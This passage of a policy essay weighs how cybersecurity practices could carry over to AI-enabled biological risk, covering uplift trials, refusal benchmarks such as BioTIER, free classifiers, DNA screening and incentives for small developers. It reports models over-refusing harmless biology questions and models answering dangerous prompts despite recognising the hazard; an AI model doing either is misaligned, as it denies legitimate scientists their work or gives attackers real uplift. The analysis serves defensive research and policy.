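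Biological defenders get very few such lessons. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting how likely a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer in the final round was 0.2%, a rate of about one such outbreak every 500 years.

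According to *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks. That is some evidence that cheaper technology does not automatically produce attackers, but the record of past attacks is a poor guide to the risk of very large outbreaks. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the chance of at least one such outbreak in twenty years is about 4%. If the yearly risk more than tripled to 0.7%, that chance would be about 13%, so the most likely outcome would still be twenty years without one.

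AI developers may see attempts that never become attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Records of such cases could give biosecurity defenders a partial substitute for the daily incidents that cyber defenders learn from, though sharing them widely may be dangerous.

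### Whether anyone can repair the flaw

A software company can send one fix to every customer, and the company or a friendly researcher can look for flaws before attackers do. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses simple models of attacks on software flaws and finds that extra investment on both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. One intuition is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough will find most of those that attackers would have found.

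AI can speed up the search for software weaknesses. Before releasing Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding and exploiting them, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could find exposed systems first. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to do it.

Vaccines cannot be delivered as quickly as software updates. A vaccine has to be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and distributed, and even the COVID-19 vaccines, developed in record time, took most of a year. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens or try to alter one.

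In cybersecurity, a shared list of known flaws helps because thousands of organisations run the same software. Lists of dangerous pathogens work less well in biology. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that evaluators should test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible, rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. Biologists can now move traits between organisms, so an organism with a harmless-looking name may have a dangerous trait. A fixed list can also make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues still consider lists useful for controlling access to whole organisms.

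Biological vulnerabilities do take longer to fix than software flaws, but software owners are slow too, even when CISA scans their networks for them. AI models are also software. A developer can quickly tighten a weak filter on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

### How far the harm spreads

Malware such as Mirai can also spread by itself, but a device's owner can usually wipe the device and start again. Pannu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between biological agents. Toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can harm many people, but the harm is self-limited, while a transmissible pathogen can spread unchecked and overwhelm health systems. They want evaluators to test first for capabilities that could lead to pandemics. A poisoning would therefore be closer in reach to an ordinary cyberattack than to a pandemic.

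The research organisation RAND examined the balance between attack and defence in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues. As Stephen Turner summarises it in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of the five asymmetries they identify favour the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply faster than defenders can make vaccines and treatments.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions.
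- An attacker can pick one agent, place and time, while defenders must prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defence could be catastrophic.

The fifth, access to money, equipment and open science, favours defenders, though Turner warns that this advantage could shrink.

Turner points out that cyber defenders, too, must find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Several of the differences in the RAND argument are therefore differences of degree. The point about repeated failure also seems to apply more strongly to hackers. A program can retry a failed login a second later with nothing lost, while a failed attempt to grow a pathogen uses up materials, takes weeks and may infect the person doing it or attract the police.

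### The physical steps between advice and harm

An AI model that finds a software flaw can also write and run the attack. In biology, somebody still has to get materials and equipment and carry out a procedure. SecureBio argues that this makes danger thresholds harder to define than in cybersecurity. Evaluators can check whether a model broke into a test computer, but biological help ranges from explaining a textbook to solving a problem that would have stopped the attacker. No single test score marks when a model becomes dangerous, so a government that pays for evaluations would also have to decide what result should trigger action.

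The same physical steps give defenders chances to intervene, because an attacker has to buy supplies and find somewhere to work. According to the policy analysis in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), defenders may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off access to information and materials. A state programme can mostly get around such barriers, so other governments have to deter it. AI safeguards therefore mainly defend against individuals and small groups.

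In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people overrate the protection that the physical steps give. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Their employer, SecureBio, builds biosecurity tests and wants more government support for them, so it has some interest in this conclusion. Still, American universities award well over 100,000 biology degrees a year, so ordinary laboratory work is probably not beyond most determined people.

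DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but AI may weaken this defence. In a computer-only test of whether models could get sequences past screening tools, the best of 13 open-weight models averaged 46.2%, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test covered only ten sequences, three AI models graded it, and nobody placed a real order. The result is still a reason to strengthen screening rather than assume it will hold.

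### Borrowing methods from cybersecurity

*Perspective*, a paper for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues for treating the two fields as similar. Cybersecurity once relied on a strong outer wall but has moved towards "zero trust", in which defenders assume an intruder is already inside, keep checking every user and protect the data itself. The paper recommends a similar approach to AI and biology, with secure tracking of biological designs, red-teaming before an attack and shared threat intelligence. Like Pannu and colleagues, it warns that lists of known threats will miss new ones.

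How well cybersecurity practices apply to biology depends on the stage of an attack. Continuous checking makes sense while someone is still designing a sequence or ordering materials, because defenders can stop the process. Assuming a breach helps much less after a biological agent is released, because a population can't be restored from a backup. Red-teaming also carries over only in part. Testers can steal a bank's money and then return it, but a biological red team has to stop at a written plan or a harmless stand-in. There is also less threat intelligence to share, because biology has few incidents.

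### The incentive to install a safeguard

A simple formula shows why the question of who bears the loss matters so much. A firm that cares only about money will adopt a safeguard when

s × Δp × L > c

where s is the firm's share of the loss, Δp is the cut in the yearly probability of the loss, L is the size of the loss, and c is the yearly cost of the safeguard. Society as a whole gains whenever Δp × L is greater than c, whoever bears the loss. The two cases below use invented numbers.

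| | Cyber case (invented) | Biological case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's share of the loss, s | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Cut in probability, Δp | 5% | one in a million |
| Loss, L | $2 million | $10 billion |
| Firm's expected gain | $80,000 | $10 |
| Society's expected gain | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost, c | $20,000 | $1,000 |

In the cyber case, the firm would buy the protection at full price, and a free service mostly helps it start sooner or afford the protection at all. In the biological case, the firm would have to spend $1,000 to gain $10, so it declines, even though the purchase would leave society $9,000 better off.

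Making the tool cheaper does not help much until it costs less than $10. At the Californian economists' rate of $56.40 an hour, $10 pays for about eleven minutes of work, and installing even a free filter takes longer than that. The filter may also annoy customers. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests across all the categories it tested, but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. A start-up whose customers are biologists would notice if its model turned away almost one in five harmless questions.

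The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. With the other numbers unchanged, the safeguard is worthwhile for society if it cuts the probability by more than one in ten million, but for the firm only if it cuts it by more than one in ten thousand. Between those two figures, the firm will not act by itself, but the public has a reason to make it act. If AI models add so little risk that the reduction falls below this range, the safeguard is a waste of money, and if they add so much that it falls above the range, even a selfish firm should want the safeguard.

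Real firms have other motives. Their founders may care about preventing a pandemic, a large customer may insist on safeguards, or the firms may fear bad publicity. Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection AI could have released it without refusal training, but the company trained it to refuse anyway. Fear of bad publicity is a stronger motive for well-known companies than for a three-person start-up, which has little reputation to lose. A government may need to do more than give such a firm a free tool, perhaps by paying for the staff time or making safeguards a condition of a grant.

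### Nine protected networks and the tenth model

Whether one developer's safeguard reduces the risk at all also depends on what other developers do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 with an imaginary island, Anarchia, where each citizen owns a stretch of coast and decides how high a sea wall to build there. Water that comes over the lowest wall floods the whole island, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest of the other walls. This makes flood protection a weakest-link good. Hal Varian, another economist, later applied the idea to the reliability of computer systems. He showed that in weakest-link cases, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the level of safety for everybody. Among AI developers, that would probably be a small firm with few assets and many other concerns.

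Separate computer networks mostly don't work this way. Suppose ten towns each have a 10% chance of a break-in every year, and free scanning halves it. Enrolling nine towns lowers the expected number of break-ins per year from 1 to 0.55, a reduction 90% as large as scanning all ten would achieve. The nine towns are still mostly better off, although some criminals will turn to the tenth town instead and can also get into a protected network through a connected contractor, as happened to Target.

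Now suppose there are ten equally capable AI models, and nine have excellent safeguards. Someone who wants dangerous help can use the tenth and get as much of it as if none had safeguards. In the formula, Δp is about zero for each of the nine developers as long as the tenth doesn't add safeguards, so neither the firm nor society gains from any one of the nine developers' safeguards alone. This problem is even worse than a firm bearing only a small share of the loss, because making the nine developers liable would not solve it.

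The example assumes that the models are equally capable and that users can easily switch between them. The first assumption probably doesn't hold for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says the model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, safeguards on Fable 5 protect people even when weaker models have none. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as unusually capable, but this view also works against that interest, because it leads Anthropic to restrict what biologists can do with the model.

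The gaps between open-weight models are smaller, at least on tests of knowledge. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on a SecureBio test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. All 13 beat the reference score of 31% for human experts, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other, at 60% to 61%. An attacker who lost access to one of those five could switch to another with little loss. The gaps are wider on tasks with many steps. Beam, which scored highest on the knowledge test, averaged only 27.9% on the DNA-screening task, against 46.2% for the leader, Kimi K3. Safeguards on the best agents might therefore delay attackers somewhat even if weaker models stay open.

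Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as limited, partly on the basis of such tests. That rating may well be correct. But any mid-tier developer could say the same about its own model, and each could be right even though their models together give attackers plenty of choice.

The difficulty of switching models also varies. Moving from one chatbot to another takes minutes. Running a large open model privately is harder. Beam, for example, has about 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so an attacker would need to rent or buy powerful hardware. An attacker who uses a hosting company instead may leave records. A refusal may also stop someone who is only half committed. So the tenth model is a bigger problem with patient, technically able attackers than with impulsive ones, and there is little evidence about how many of each exist.

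### How much do AI models help?

The case for public spending on safeguards depends on how much uplift the models provide. The best-known sceptical evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the randomised trial that Provos cited for its cost to a start-up. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that mimic the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off.

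In the model group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). People with models did better on four of five individual tasks and got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to succeed.

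A later study also found little uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with slight scientific training to write attack plans on paper, some with a pre-release model and some with only the internet. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Only radiological weapons had material uplift, and biology, with about 140 participants, had the least uplift of the four weapon types tested. Smaller gains could still exist, because uplift counted only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant for both new and revised plans.

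Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Of the novices with LLMs, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards.

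The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. This is a fair warning about the multiplier, but the questions are very hard. On one of the study's tests, according to Reflection AI, 14% is above the average score for biologists with doctorates. A novice who gets 17% right may have little absolute skill and still be roughly as good as a specialist at that kind of question.

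The two novice trials mostly used models of the same generation, so the models probably do not explain the gap between the trials' results. Laboratory work is the most natural explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may provide much more uplift for digital analysis than for physical work. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), likewise starts from the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

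*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of records from the 2025 trial, somewhat weakens that explanation. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group appeared to have asked for the right materials for one task, but only 12 (21%) completed it, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. However, many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a workable plan, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so. Those 29 may have been more able than the others, which would make 41% too optimistic for novices in general.

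Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that earlier models made. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models answer biology questions better than before but still have trouble designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what stopped the novices in 2025. Better models should already have removed part of the obstacle if it was mainly bad advice, but much less of it if it was mainly poor lab skills. The original trial was too small to tell which, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had planned for. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It also studied novices, while trained people, such as the scientists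 Anthropic blocked in September, are better placed to notice when a model is wrong and ask a better question.

### What each view implies for public money

Someone who thinks uplift is small should not spend much on giving every start-up a safeguard. The money would do more if spent on physical steps, such as screening DNA orders, or on faster vaccines and outbreak detection, which also help against natural epidemics. Cheap tests would still be worthwhile to give warning if the models improve.

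Someone who thinks that uplift is already large, or soon will be, should want safeguards in place before the first attack, because there are so few warnings in biology. The weakest-link argument is then a reason to start with the most capable unprotected models, wherever they come from, rather than simply with the developers who apply first. It is also a reason to pay developers to install safeguards, or require them to, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

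Parry and colleagues' survey allows a rough estimate of the money at stake. Forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. If each such outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year in expected losses. Safeguards could prevent only part of that, and the estimates are extremely uncertain. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

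Both camps should want a better trial. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, between its estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two of the benchmarks. A repeat would need about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the same cost per person, that would come to roughly $8 million, which is what CISA spends on its automated threat feed in eight months.

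## Could free tests and safeguards reach small AI developers?

Small developers can already get some free biosecurity help, but mostly the kind that doesn't require an expert's time. Anyone can download software for running tests and models that filter dangerous questions, and SecureBio gives developers its BioTIER refusal test on request. Governments have provided expert testing almost entirely to the largest laboratories. The free filters are also much less effective than the patches that usually follow a network scan.

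### A scan and a test side by side

Suppose a six-person start-up adapts an open-weight model to help biologists plan experiments and sells access to it over the internet. CISA could scan the start-up's servers, and the start-up could run BioTIER on its model.

| Step | Network scan | BioTIER refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm submits | Internet addresses and signed forms | A request to SecureBio for access to the test |
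| Reference list | Published lists of known software flaws | 542 expert-written prompts, available only on request |
| Automation | Nearly complete, with a repeat at least weekly | Software runs the prompts and AI models grade the answers |
| Output | A list of flaws with recommended fixes | The share of dangerous prompts refused and of harmless ones answered |
| Remedy | Usually a patch from the software vendor | Whatever the developer can work out |
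| Cost of one more user | A little computing | A little more computing, plus a check on who is asking |

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt to a model ten times, for a total of 5,420 answers per model. If an answer averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model cost $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $108, and grading would add a smaller sum. A model that reasons at length before answering could cost several times as much, but still far less than the $1.9 million that METR estimated for the 2025 laboratory trial.

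The bigger difference is that problems found in a language model are harder to fix. When a security scan finds a flaw, another company usually made the faulty product and writes the patch, so the start-up only has to install it. A language model's hazardous knowledge is spread across billions of parameters and mixed with the biology that customers pay for, so it can't be removed by replacing a faulty line of code.

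The start-up could train the model to refuse more questions, put a filter in front of it, or switch to another model. It could not remove hazardous material from the training data without training a new model from scratch, which few small firms can afford. Even that may not be enough. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, found with several research partners that harmful knowledge may persist in open-weight biology models after developers filter the training data.

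Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do almost nothing to fix safety problems found later. A software vendor can't force anyone to install a patch either, but the owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the fix. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the old copy. Developers who publish weights therefore need testing before release, while those who run models on their own servers can keep testing and correcting them afterward.

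Hosted models change quickly, and not always for the better. Marshall and colleagues found that between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous prompts refused by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Over the same period, the share refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. A free testing service would need to repeat its tests, much as CISA repeats its scans.

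### Who gets government testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the government renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American laboratories now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

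These evaluations can test much more than whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what the model can do. CAISI can also test in classified settings and call on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The group covers biological security, and its founding members included the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A start-up would struggle to hire anyone with that experience.

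In principle, a small developer could ask CAISI to test its models, because the commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. But NIST's announcement describes agreements with a few named companies and includes no application form or eligibility rule like those CISA publishes for scanning. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, or one or two a month since 2024. At two a month, testing 100 start-ups would take more than four years. The announcement does not break the evaluations down by subject, so it is unclear how many covered biology.

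Newer federal efforts also favor large firms. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalized voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests. More than a month later it had not published the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so start-ups could not copy the method. The companies that have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

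A small developer that publishes its weights may have its model tested without asking. CAISI has looked for vendors that can quickly set up newly released open-weight models for it to examine, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. These tests would alert the government to a dangerous model only after anyone could have downloaded it.

The UK AI Security Institute has also concentrated its expert testing on leading companies' models, but any developer can use Inspect, its free, open-source program that puts test questions to a model and records the results. SecureBio used Inspect to run BioTIER. To judge biological risk, a developer still has to supply suitable questions and interpret the answers, and NIST's draft AI 800-1 guidance likewise leaves that work to the developer.

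### Building a test that many developers can use

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) proposed that the government or a third party offer a standard set of tests for models trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, so that each developer would not have to build its own. These models do not answer in sentences, so written questions do not suit them, and the center conceded that automating tests for so many kinds of model remains difficult.

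As a cheaper start, the center suggested reusing benchmarks that developers already run to measure performance. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, compared a version trained without data on worrying viruses with one trained on all the data. The filtered version did worse on viral proteins without losing too much ability on others. A small developer would save a lot of work by using existing benchmark data, but would have to train its model twice to make the same comparison.

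CAISI has built a chemistry test with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. The benchmark appeared 20 months after the partnership began. The government chose chemistry as its subject, so a biology test would need another round of work.

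Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely. Published tests are therefore less clearly a public good than security guides, which stay just as useful however many firms read them, because a test loses value if developers train on its questions. A government could keep the questions private and offer grading as a service, so a start-up would submit a model and get back a score. NIST already uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas on its AI Technology Evaluation platform, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

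### What BioTIER measures

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's prompts by hand and reviewed them in three rounds. There are 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for everyone, and 149 on research with both good and harmful uses, which it should answer only for verified scientists. It should always answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions close to risky subjects. Without this last group, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

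AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request access to BioTIER, a test of biosecurity safeguards, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Philanthropic funders and several AI firms helped pay for the test, so it isn't strictly a public service, though Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no part in its content. SecureBio has run it on 52 models, all from ten major developers, so the results don't cover start-ups' adaptations of other developers' models.

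Marshall and colleagues found that refusal rates for dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across 52 models. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, refused only 47.1%, so a start-up that adapts an open-weight model begins with weak safeguards even if it does nothing to weaken them further. On one topic, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons, most of the models answered every dangerous prompt. A small developer writing its own test questions could easily miss a gap that leading companies also missed.

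More refusals don't always mean a better safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while several other Claude models refused over 90% of the dangerous prompts and answered more than 86% of the harmless ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) also argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. Their test has 47 sets of three prompts that pose the same task and differ only in biological risk.

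BioTIER counts an answer as a failure to refuse even if it is incomplete or wrong, so it measures how easily a user can get a response, not how much the response would help. It also does not cover long conversations, languages other than English or attempts to get around the safeguards. An open-weight model's score applies only to the version SecureBio tested, not to retrained copies.

A second test, BioSecBench-Refusal, mixes routine research tasks with tasks that conceal a hazard. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. In BioTIER, by contrast, most models answered over 98% of harmless prompts. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual,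 which may explain much of the difference. A start-up whose customers do laboratory research would learn more from running both tests than from either alone.

### Free filters

A developer that gets a bad score can download a free safeguard model without approval and use it to filter its users' questions, but the existing safeguard models seem poorly suited to biology.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* compared six open source classifiers on 73 tasks adapted from BioSecBench-Refusal. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also blocked 55% of legitimate research. Another classifier accepted 88% of legitimate research but caught only 9% of threats.

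Those error rates would be worse in daily use than they look, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At the rates LatchBio measured, Llama Guard 4 would block about 550 of the 999 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of catching the dangerous one. It would block more than 700 harmless requests for every dangerous one it caught. A start-up that sells to biologists would probably switch it off quickly.

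LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has some reason to dislike filters that obstruct them, and 73 tasks is a small sample. Most of the filters were built to catch harmful content in general, and the tasks came with long data files that ordinary customers might not send. Large developers also combine filters with other safeguards. Even so, the results suggest that a government could do more good by paying for a filter made for biology than by telling small firms about the ones they can already download. Like a benchmark, such a filter would have a large fixed cost and a small cost for each extra user. It would protect only hosted models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the filter.

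### DNA screening as a precedent

Firms can already get one biosecurity safeguard for free, software that screens DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order have an incentive problem like that of AI developers, because a dangerous shipment would mostly hurt other people. They are therefore a closer precedent for AI developers than the water utilities and town governments that use CISA's scans.

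The Common Mechanism is a free, open-source program that checks DNA orders for sequences of concern and finds the closest matches to regulated pathogens, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI, a security nonprofit, developed it with the World Economic Forum and outside experts to give every DNA provider access to screening tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) launched it in May 2024. SecureDNA is another free service that uses encryption to keep customers' orders private. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also lists BLAST, a free sequence-search tool from a US government centre, which sellers can adapt for screening.

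*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) explains that, besides using the software, sellers need to check who the customer is and have someone with scientific training review flagged or ambiguous orders. This review can cost more than the software. A seller can respond to a bad result by not shipping the order, but an AI developer has no equally simple remedy for a bad test score.

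Hovde and colleagues do not count the sellers that use the free tools. They report an estimate that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, so roughly 80% are screened with a free, commercial or in-house tool. Free software can't have caused most of that screening, because the large sellers formed an industry consortium in 2009 and committed to screening, 15 years before the Common Mechanism launched.

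Customer demand probably mattered more than price in getting sellers to screen. The Biden and Trump administrations both required recipients of federal research money to buy from sellers that screen, which gave any company with university customers a commercial reason to screen. After the free tool's launch, IBBIS still described adoption of voluntary screening standards as uneven, particularly among smaller providers. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has compared similar sellers with and without federally funded customers.

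The free tool and the rules also reinforce each other. Government lists of screening tools give a small DNA seller an obvious place to start, and the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* notes that major lists for complying with government frameworks now include the Common Mechanism. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and scientists, nearly all of whom said the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. A clear standard could remove that uncertainty, but free software does not. An AI start-up whose model scored 60% on a refusal test would face the same uncertainty, since no law defines a passing score.

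Hovde and colleagues want mandatory screening and reject the worry that it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. They argue that free tools keep the cost low and that small DNA companies compete on specialised products, for which screening is a minor expense. Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports such rules, but the argument is plausible for DNA. It is less convincing for AI, where fixing a model that fails a test may cost far more than the test.

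### A purchasing condition

The DNA precedent suggests tying free tests to public money. SecureBio proposes that the federal government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. The DNA rule is broader because it also covers what grant recipients buy. A similar rule for AI could require federally funded biologists to use tested models, which would give the six-person start-up a strong reason to have its model tested.

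Without a free test, such a condition could repeat the problems of the Defense Department's certification scheme, with its $104,670 outside assessments and shortage of assessors. An automated test that costs a few hundred dollars would avoid most of that expense. The government would still have to check that the firm had tested the model it sells, since self-reported scores worked badly for defence suppliers. Running the test as a central grading service would help, because the firm would not grade its own test.

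Deeper evaluations would need another source of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect opt-in industry fees, accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so no company could choose its own. Fees could also keep the service running when Congress misses a budget deadline. A small developer would benefit only if the fees rose steeply with revenue, as Health-ISAC's dues do in dollar terms, or if larger members paid its entire fee.

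The main gap in any purchasing condition is that it gives no incentive to developers without publicly funded customers, such as a hobbyist who adapts a model and gives away the weights.

### A legal safe harbour

SecureBio also suggests liability protection for developers that submit their models to testing and deal with the risks it reveals. This should appeal to large companies but much less to small ones. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion after a disaster has an expected cost of $1 million a year for a company that could pay in full, but only $1,000 for a start-up worth $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. At the $56.40 an hour used earlier, $1,000 buys about 18 hours of work, which might be enough to run a refusal test but probably not to fix the problems it finds.

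Legal protection must therefore depend on developers acting on the results. Otherwise, a company could pay for a test, ignore a bad score and be safer from lawsuits than before. But this condition requires a definition of adequate action, which raises the DNA sellers' question again about what is good enough. Legal protection may also fail to keep developers involved, since most participants left CISA's threat feed despite the protection in the 2015 sharing law.

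A 2026 Virginia law directed a state commission to study whether expert bodies could run a voluntary scheme that checks AI systems against safety benchmarks and gives those that pass a seal of approval. A seal might be more useful to a start-up than legal protection, because it helps customers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves. It would do little for a firm whose customers don't care about biosecurity.

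### Default inclusion by hosting services

Cloud companies and model-hosting services could build the safeguards into their platforms, so that small developers would get them without applying. This would address the incentive problem, because developers would not have to spend time installing filters themselves.

Similarly, some screening companies offer to handle all the checks on sequences and customers for DNA sellers, and NTI planned to build the Common Mechanism into benchtop machines that make DNA. Among AI services, Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher refusal rate in July coincided with a switch from refusals by the model to refusals by Google's service. A start-up using the model through that service would have got the stronger safeguard without changing anything.

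A hosting service could also test uploaded models before anyone can download the weights. If it received 10,000 new models a month and each test cost $108, testing would cost about $1.1 million a month, roughly what CISA spends on its threat feed. Testing only models above a certain level of ability would cost much less. The service could hold back a model with a bad result while its developer looked for a remedy, although the developer could still publish it elsewhere.

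A bad filter would do more damage as a default than as an option. If a host installed one that blocked half of legitimate biology, scientists would turn it off or move to another host, and their complaints might discredit better filters later. A default filter would therefore need to be accurate and give verified researchers a quick way past it. BioTIER's separate category for dual-use research could help define who should get access to what, but Marshall and colleagues point out that verifying a scientist's intentions is harder than verifying their identity.

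## Can findings about biological misuse be shared like cyber threats?

A filter or refusal test goes out of date when someone discovers a new way around it, and that person has to decide whom to tell. Computer security has a routine for this, which works because somebody can usually repair the flaw. The routine also suits some biological findings, mainly those about faulty software. When no complete fix exists, a published description may help attackers for years, so defenders may do better to share any partial fix widely and the finding with only a few people.

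### Coordinated disclosure

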